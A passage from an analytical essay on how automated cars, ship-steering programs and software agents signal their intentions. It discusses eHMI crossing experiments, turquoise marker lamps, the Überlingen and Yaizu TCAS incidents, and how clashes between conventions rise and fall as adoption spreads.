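Several signals at once can cancel the benefit of a single signal. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars. The cars drove at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and in every trial those in one lane yielded while those in the other did not. Some cars had no display, some displayed their own behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some displayed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). The table gives the average wait before people stepped out.

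| Displays in the near lane | Displays in the far lane | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.7 seconds |
| Description | None | 8.9 seconds |
| Instruction | None | 7.6 seconds |
| None | Description | 9.5 seconds |
| None | Instruction | 9.1 seconds |
| Description | Description | 15.0 seconds |
| Instruction | Instruction | 13.6 seconds |
| Description | Instruction | 14.2 seconds |
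| Instruction | Description | 13.4 seconds |

Compared with no displays, displays in one lane shortened the wait and displays in both lanes lengthened it. The longest wait was only 3.3 seconds above the baseline, less than the time between two cars, so the delay is minor. Pedestrians' mistakes are more serious. Ye and colleagues counted a pedestrian as misled if a yielding car in one lane displayed its message and the pedestrian then spent unusually little time looking at, and waiting for, the non-yielding cars in the other lane. In such conditions, instructions misled people more often than descriptions did, although participants had rated instructions as more useful and satisfying.

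This is probably because "Braking" describes only the car itself, whereas "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole street, which one car cannot give. Everyone nearby can also see the sign, so a cyclist may act on a message meant for a pedestrian.

The participants were aged 20 to 28, 35 of the 45 worked in or studied transport, and the cars were slow. Older people on a faster road might respond differently, but they would probably not find two conflicting messages easier to interpret.

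### Turquoise lamps

A marker lamp is a simpler signal that software is driving. Whether this is true depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the system asks them to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set limits. SAE, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, recommends turquoise lamps for cars that are driving themselves.

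In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for its Level 3 cars. The Californian approval covered only test cars, and the California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) describes it as an experimental permit for studying how other road users behave around the lamps. Mercedes-Benz then tested a fleet with the lamps on public roads in the United States and Germany. According to *ADS Marker Lamps*, the lamps did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk to others. But the company was testing its own product, and most of the drivers who encountered the cars had probably never seen such a lamp. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz has since replaced the Level 3 system planned for the 2026 S-Class in the United States with one that the driver must supervise.

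The American road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed national rules on 23 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), a car could have four to eight steady cyan lamps, which would light up only when nobody inside is expected to watch the road. The lamps would be optional, and a driverless car without them would still be legal, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. People therefore could not conclude from the lack of lit lamps that someone inside was expected to watch the road. A police officer who saw someone playing a video game behind the wheel of an unlit car could not be sure that the person was breaking the law. Ships' officers in fog had the same trouble with radar, because seeing no sign that another ship was using it did not mean that it wasn't.

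The United Nations is also working on a regulation. A September 2026 draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules, would require the lamps to switch on automatically when the system takes over the driving, but it tentatively lets governments ban them. Another proposal from that month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists the lamps' purposes as social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and smooth passage for emergency vehicles, but does not include helping other drivers predict the car.

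The lamp is also useful only if there is a good rule on who may use it. Smith's *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* describes cars in a Chinese shopping mall that had turquoise lamps but only Level 2 systems, which assist a driver. Suppose that 1 car in 100 is driving itself with its lamp lit, and 7 in 100 show the same lamp while only assisting a driver. Then a lit lamp means a self-driving car only one time in eight. This can happen without anyone lying, because each manufacturer can use the colour to mean something slightly different, and then nobody can rely on the signal.

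### How people treat a car they know is automated

China has had the most experience with such lamps. The carmaker Li Auto introduced blue ones in 2022 to show that driver assistance was on, and other companies copied it. According to ResearchInChina's *Automotive Lighting System Research* (2025), installations in the first half of 2025 rose elevenfold from a year earlier. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reported that the government barred manufacturers from putting the lamps on new vehicles from 27 July 2026.

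The state-affiliated standards institute gave several reasons. The lamps cause glare at night, and other drivers are more likely to tailgate or cut in front of cars that have them. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, thought drivers cut in deliberately because they expected the system to brake.

A selfish driver could reasonably cut in on a car because its lamp marks it as automated. Suppose he values a successful cut-in at 1 point and a crash at minus 50. Cutting in is then worth the risk if the other car fails to brake less than about 2 per cent of the time. If human drivers fail 3 per cent of the time and automated cars 0.1 per cent, he should stay behind human drivers and cut in on automated cars. Without the lamp he cannot tell which is which. Drivers therefore have more reason to take advantage of a labelled machine the more reliably it gives way.

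Other people react the opposite way. China gave the UN task force a survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. In it, 64.0 per cent of drivers agreed they would change lanes to keep away from an automated car, and 78.1 per cent of cyclists agreed they would slow down. Among pedestrians, 72.3 per cent reported hesitating when they saw one. Even so, 83.6 per cent of respondents wanted the cars to have marker lamps.

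The evidence of exploitation comes from statements by officials and a car executive, without published counts, and the survey recorded what people said they would do. Neither shows how often either reaction happens. If both reactions happen, a label meant to make encounters easier makes people harder for the car to predict, because some drivers keep away and others cut in.

A signal of intention avoids this because it need not reveal who is driving. Brake lights and turn signals mean the same thing on every car. The Chinese lamps sometimes interfered with these older signals, because many manufacturers put the lamps inside the turn signals, which could then glow blue. The UN proposal would switch off the marker lamp on the side where the turn signal is flashing.

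### Explaining a ship's program to seafarers

A program that steers a ship could show people what it perceives as well as what it will do. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained a neural network in simulated encounters with up to six other ships. One part of the program chooses the rudder angle, and another estimates the total future score. Yoshioka and Hashimoto split this estimate into one share for the planned route and one for each other ship, so a bad score for a ship can be read as the danger the program predicts from it. They multiplied each ship's danger score by the attention the program gave that ship and displayed the result.

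An officer still has to know what the number means. In training, the program lost points when another ship entered a zone around its own ship, which extended 6.4 ship lengths ahead, 3.2 to starboard, and 1.6 to port and astern. For the program's 340-metre ship, the zone reached about 0.5 kilometres to port, so a ship keeping pace 1 kilometre away on that side would count as no danger. An officer who did not know the zone's shape might conclude that the program had missed the other ship. The tests were simulations, so they show that the program can produce such a display, but not that officers would read it correctly.

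The survey by Jirak and colleagues comes closer to a test with seafarers. Their simulated assistant explained its advice by showing how much speed and rudder had each influenced the decision. Participants rated its output about 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 for ease of understanding, but they disagreed more about whether the explanations helped them understand the decision. A seafarer can see that the rudder mattered more than the speed without learning why the program recommended the turn.

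These explanations also go to the people responsible for the program's own ship, so the officer on the other ship sees none of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend connecting such systems to standardised ways for ships to share their routes and intentions. They also propose sharing data between ships over the VHF Data Exchange System, a radio data link that extends AIS.

If ships exchanged their planned routes, they would catch manoeuvres that cancel each other out before making them. In the earlier example of two 20-knot ships, one planned to turn 5 degrees to port and the other 28 degrees to starboard. If both sent their plans first, each would detect the clash, but both might then change their plans at the same time and clash again. They need a tie-breaker, such as a rule that the ship with the lower identification number keeps its plan and the other adapts. If the ship turning to starboard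 has the lower number, the other can match its turn, and they pass well clear. The two programs could settle this in seconds. A person on one of the bridges would have to notice the message, connect it with the right echo and accept the tie-breaker. The officers of the *Florida* and the *Chou Shan* failed at a simpler agreement by voice.

### Identifying software agents

People who deal with an agent online cannot see it as they would a car or a ship, so they depend much more on what it sends. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's messages and actions that can name the agent, its developer and whoever is responsible for it. Programs that collect web pages have long sent a line of text naming themselves, but any program can send any name. A digital signature is harder to fake, because the developer signs each message with a secret key and anyone can use the matching public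 key to check that the message came from the holder of the secret key.

A signature links a message to a name, but not to the object someone is looking at. The officer on the *Helge Ingstad* heard a genuine warning from the *Sola TS* and attributed it to another ship. A driver who received a signed message from "car 4417" would still have to work out which car had sent it. A signature also doesn't show whether someone has given the agent new instructions since it last dealt with the same person.

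Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a basic signal of identity. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, at the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty has exceptions for law enforcement, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as its start date. The same article requires those who use emotion-recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, which is closer to a signal of perception. The identification duty protects people but not other agents, and it does not require an agent to announce its next move.

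Knowing that the other party is an AI does not make it much easier to predict. In the number-guessing game, the students knew that their opponents were language models, and this moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. Different Llama models also played that game so differently that an opponent who had met a particular version before would have learned far more from the model's name and version than from the word "AI".

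Developers have also begun to standardise what agents tell each other. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025, each agent has a "card" that lists its name, provider and skills, and the agent reports the status of a task, such as in progress, finished or waiting for input. The protocol covers identity and progress but does not commit the agent to a particular next step.

Someone can misread a ship's whistle signal, and the officer who sounded it can change his mind. Software allows a kind of signal that the officer could not send, in which the announcement is also the instruction that the computer carries out. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder announces that it will delete old drafts. A colleague takes this to mean last year's, while the agent counts everything older than a month. If the agent instead lists 40 files, and the system lets it delete only those, it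 cannot depart from what it has announced.

Even with the list, the colleague may come back from lunch to find the files gone if the system deletes them after ten minutes. If it waits for his answer, the work stops whenever he is away. And if ten agents each send him 40 file names, he has 400 to check and will probably approve them unread. The system can instead keep deleted files for a month, so that he can restore them if he missed the message. It should then wait for an answer only before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or an email.

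## What happens when only some agents change

A folder that keeps deleted files for a month protects a colleague whether one agent uses it or all of them do. But most ways of keeping agents predictable depend on how many others have changed too. New equipment and conventions spread unevenly, as radar did among ships. The proposals differ most during the years when only some parties have changed.

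### How often old and new clash

Suppose that a share p of agents follows a new convention and the rest follow the old one. Two agents clash exactly when their conventions differ, so a random pair clashes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is the earlier formula for two officers who disagree about the passing side, with the share of adopters in place of the chance of error. The probability of a clash is 18 per cent when a tenth of agents have changed, 50 per cent when half have, and 18 per cent again when nine tenths have.

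The risk falls mostly on the minority. When a tenth of agents have switched, each of them clashes in 90 per cent of its meetings, while the others clash in 10 per cent, so anyone deciding alone has good reason to wait. Even a better convention may not spread by itself. If a meeting is worth 3 points when both use the new convention, 1 when both use the old one and nothing in a clash, switching gives a higher average score only once more than a quarter have switched, because 3p must exceed 1 − p, where p is the share using the new convention.

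Slower changes also cause more clashes. If adoption rises steadily from nobody to everybody, the clash rate averages one third, so a ten-year change produces ten times as many clashes as a one-year change. If several new conventions spread at once, as when programs each develop a private code in self-play, the clashes may never go away. With five equally common conventions, 80 per cent of random pairs clash.

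The formula leaves out recognition and learning, and it assumes that meetings are random, which they rarely are. If adopters recognize a follower of the old convention a share r of the time, and then use the old convention themselves, the clash rate falls to 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). People who have clashed with a new kind of agent may also expect it next time. If a share s of all meetings is between agents of the same kind because they keep to the same routes, and the rest are random, the rate is 2p(1 − p)(1 − s).

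### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has tried a new convention of this kind, in which machines choose the manoeuvre. An airborne collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to calculate when each will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that moment and tells them to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, whereas ships' officers in fog had no such system.

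On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with the same version of TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people aboard died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar and the memory of one TCAS computer. A Russian Tupolev was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles.

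A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, a practice management had tolerated for years, and he was working at two screens with different radio frequencies. He also had to guide a late Airbus to a nearby airport, but a telephone fault kept him from calling ahead. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times, but could not get through.

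| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic. | TCAS warns of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts to tell the crew to descend quickly. | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew begins to descend. | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys within about two seconds. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it. | |
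| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the pilot obeys. |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear. |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the crew keeps descending. | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. TCAS sent its instructions only to the cockpits, so he did not know that it had told the Tupolev's crew to climb.

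Any one of four conventions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The Russian right-of-way rule did not apply, because the aircraft were in German airspace, but it was the rule in the Tupolev's home country:

| Convention | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| German right-of-way rule | Hold heading and speed | Give way |
| Russian right-of-way rule | Descend | Climb |
| TCAS | Climb | Descend |
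| Controller's order | Descend | Nothing, so stay level |

The BFU thought the right-of-way rules had no practical importance here because the crews could not judge each other's paths by eye at night. The collision came from combining the last two rows. The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet before the impact. Even at the gentler rate that TCAS ordered first, it would have passed more than 500 feet below a Tupolev that had stayed level. The Tupolev's descent alone would also have taken it well below a level Boeing. The two descents cancelled each other out, as ships' manoeuvres in fog can.

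TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two stayed so close in altitude as they descended that they never met this condition.

### What the two crews had not both adopted

Every aircraft in this encounter had TCAS, but the crews did not share a rule about whom to obey when the system and a controller disagreed. BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. One document left pilots free to use their best judgement, while another prohibited manoeuvres against the system's orders, but in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual also prohibited manoeuvres against the system's orders, but described the controller's instructions as among the most important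 means of avoiding collisions.

The system had been compulsory in the United States since 1993 and in Europe since 2000, but Russia did not require it on domestic flights. The Tupolev's operator fitted it only to aircraft that flew where it was compulsory. In the first half of 2002, the two pilots at the controls had made 12 and 4 flights abroad with it, and neither had received a real order from it. They had studied it in a classroom and a parked aircraft, while the Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator. BFU could not establish why the instructor obeyed the controller instead of the system. He may have trusted controllers more, doubted that the system's orders took priority over a controller's, or not known that the other crew would hear the opposite order.

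TCAS can still prevent a collision when the other aircraft does nothing, but often can't when the other crew is following someone else's instructions. The Boeing's descent would have been enough to avoid the collision if the Tupolev had done nothing. The investigators' conclusion that TCAS "only makes sense if worldwide all crews rely on the system" is therefore too strong as a description of how it works.

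### A warning from Japan, and a clearer rule

Something very similar had happened seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 and DC-10 approached each other near the city of Yaizu. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, the controller told the 747 to descend just as TCAS told it to climb. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend. The 747's pilot also descended, because he could see the DC-10's trail and judged that this would take him clear. Both crews swerved at the last moment, and the aircraft passed an estimated 130 feet apart. The swerve injured 100 people on the 747.

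Both crews worked for the same airline, so national differences cannot explain why they followed instructions from different sources. The investigators calculated that the 747 would have reached 37,800 feet if its crew had followed the order to climb, while the DC-10 was descending from 37,000 feet.

After Überlingen, the journalist Fullbrook reported that Japan had wanted the international rules to give TCAS precedence over controllers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, then changed its rules. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also changed the system so that version 7.1 can reverse its orders in encounters like the one near Yaizu.

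A clear rule has not produced uniform behaviour. In a Eurocontrol analysis that FlightGlobal reported, pilots were following the system's first order correctly after eight seconds in only 38 per cent of cases. They did not follow it in nearly 24 per cent, and in 33 per cent they went the opposite way. If two crews responded independently at these rates, one would obey and the other would do the opposite in about 25 per cent of encounters. Not all of these encounters would be near-collisions, because some orders only ask a crew to climb or descend more slowly. Eurocontrol said its data could not show directly whether safety had suffered. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who assessed pilots' compliance for Eurocontrol, also found that some aircraft fly over Europe every day with the system out of service, or set to give warnings without orders.

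### One manoeuvre for both kinds of partner

TCAS chooses a manoeuvre that fits the other aircraft's, and relies on the other crew to carry theirs out. Garcia-Frias, who published a series of papers on ships' collision rules starting in 1960, wanted a manoeuvre that would be safe whether or not the other ship cooperated. Kemp describes the two rules that resulted. They use the other ship's bearing, measured clockwise from one's own bow, so 90 degrees is directly to starboard and 180 is directly behind.

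- If both ships act, each turns until the other lies between 150 and 330 degrees. Each then has the other behind it or on its port side, and their courses no longer meet.
- If the other ship may have no radar, the ship with radar acts alone. When they are two miles apart, it turns until the other lies between 120 and 240 degrees, which is within 60 degrees of directly behind.

The second rule works only if the other ship is no faster, so Garcia-Frias wanted ships without radar to stay below about 6 knots and ships with radar to go faster than that. The worst case is two ships of equal speed with the other ship at 120 degrees. If the other ship's course is θ degrees away from a line straight at the first ship, on the side towards which the first ship is moving, its line of relative motion makes an angle of 60 − θ/2 degrees with the line of sight. The ships get closer only while θ is less than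 60, so this angle stays above 30 degrees. They therefore always pass more than 2 miles × sin 30°, or one mile, apart.

The two ranges overlap between 150 and 240 degrees. An officer who puts the other ship in this overlap satisfies both rules, so he does not have to know whether anybody on that ship has seen him, and the value of p in the clash formula no longer matters.

In a simple crossing encounter that Kemp drew, one ship would have to turn at least 100 degrees to starboard. In crowded water, a turn that large would often send the ship towards another. Kemp also thought a fixed distance of two miles was far too much for small ships and far too little for large ones.

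### Mixed traffic on the road

The same issue arises when automated cars follow a rule that other drivers ignore. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h, most drivers do 65, and automated cars keep to the limit. If a road has ten cars per kilometre in one direction, room to overtake, and a share p of automated cars, the number of overtakings per kilometre per hour is 10p × 10(1 − p) × 15, which is the clash formula multiplied by 750. That is 135 when a tenth of the cars are automated, 375 when half are, and 135 again when nine tenths are. On a road with no room to overtake, one automated car makes everyone behind it keep to the limit too.

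Partial adoption can have different effects for equipment than for rules. A warning sent from car to car about a hidden cyclist helps only if the car in front can send it and the one behind can receive it. A car that can avoid a crash by itself helps in every encounter it has. The table compares these cases with a clash of conventions, assuming cars meet at random.

| Share of cars that have changed | Old and new conventions clash | Both cars have the equipment | At least one car has it |
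|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 99% |

Car-to-car warnings therefore do almost nothing in the early years, when an unusual car is most likely to surprise people. Brake lights are useful even on the first car that has them, because every driver already knows what they mean.

### Which proposal copes best

While few agents have changed, acting as people do works best because it keeps the old convention. Its weakness is that one party may perceive more than the other. If a share p of road users has better sensors, exactly one of the two parties has them in 2p(1 − p) of meetings. In those meetings, a human-like agent may suddenly do something that the other party cannot explain. The remedy is an action that is safe even if the other party misunderstands it, such as Garcia-Frias's turn or early, gentle braking for a hidden cyclist.

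Signalling comes second, and its value depends on who can already read the signal. A new lamp could raise r, the chance of recognition, but people have to learn what it means, and some may take advantage of the cars that carry it. Signals between machines work only if both parties have the equipment. Both Überlingen crews had it, but the signals failed because one crew did not act on them, so knowing that a partner has the equipment is not enough to predict what the partner will do.

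Fixed rules rank last of the three approaches where people commonly break the rule, as they do with speed in fog, because the clash formula then applies in full. Where people keep the rule, an agent that follows it acts as they do. Separation is a partial exception, since whoever controls the entrance can require everyone inside to change. European governments did this with TCAS. After the last exemptions ended in September 2001, operators from one part of the region could no longer fly many of their aircraft there, according to a conference paper published by ICAO. But the check covered only whether an aircraft had the equipment, so the Tupolev passed it.

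But published rules may work better than copying people where agents mostly meet other agents. Different developers might copy different people, while a published rule gives them all the same convention. Programs can check that a partner uses the rule before relying on it. Published rules also do better where people have no settled custom to copy, as when Kemp's officers split evenly over what to do about a ship that would pass a mile to starboard.

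Fixed rules would move up the ranking if evidence showed that drivers stop misjudging strictly law-abiding cars after meeting one five or ten times, since anyone can look the rules up and they change less often than software does. Signalling would rank above imitation if an agent's better sensors turned out to matter in a large share of encounters.

Comparing towns with different shares of automated cars could help show whether conflicts come from clashing conventions or from faults in the automated cars. If clashing conventions are the cause, the rate of conflicts per encounter should rise to about 2.8 times its initial level as the automated share goes from 10 to 50 per cent, then fall as the share grows further. If faults are the cause, the rate should rise to about four times its initial level over the same range and keep rising.
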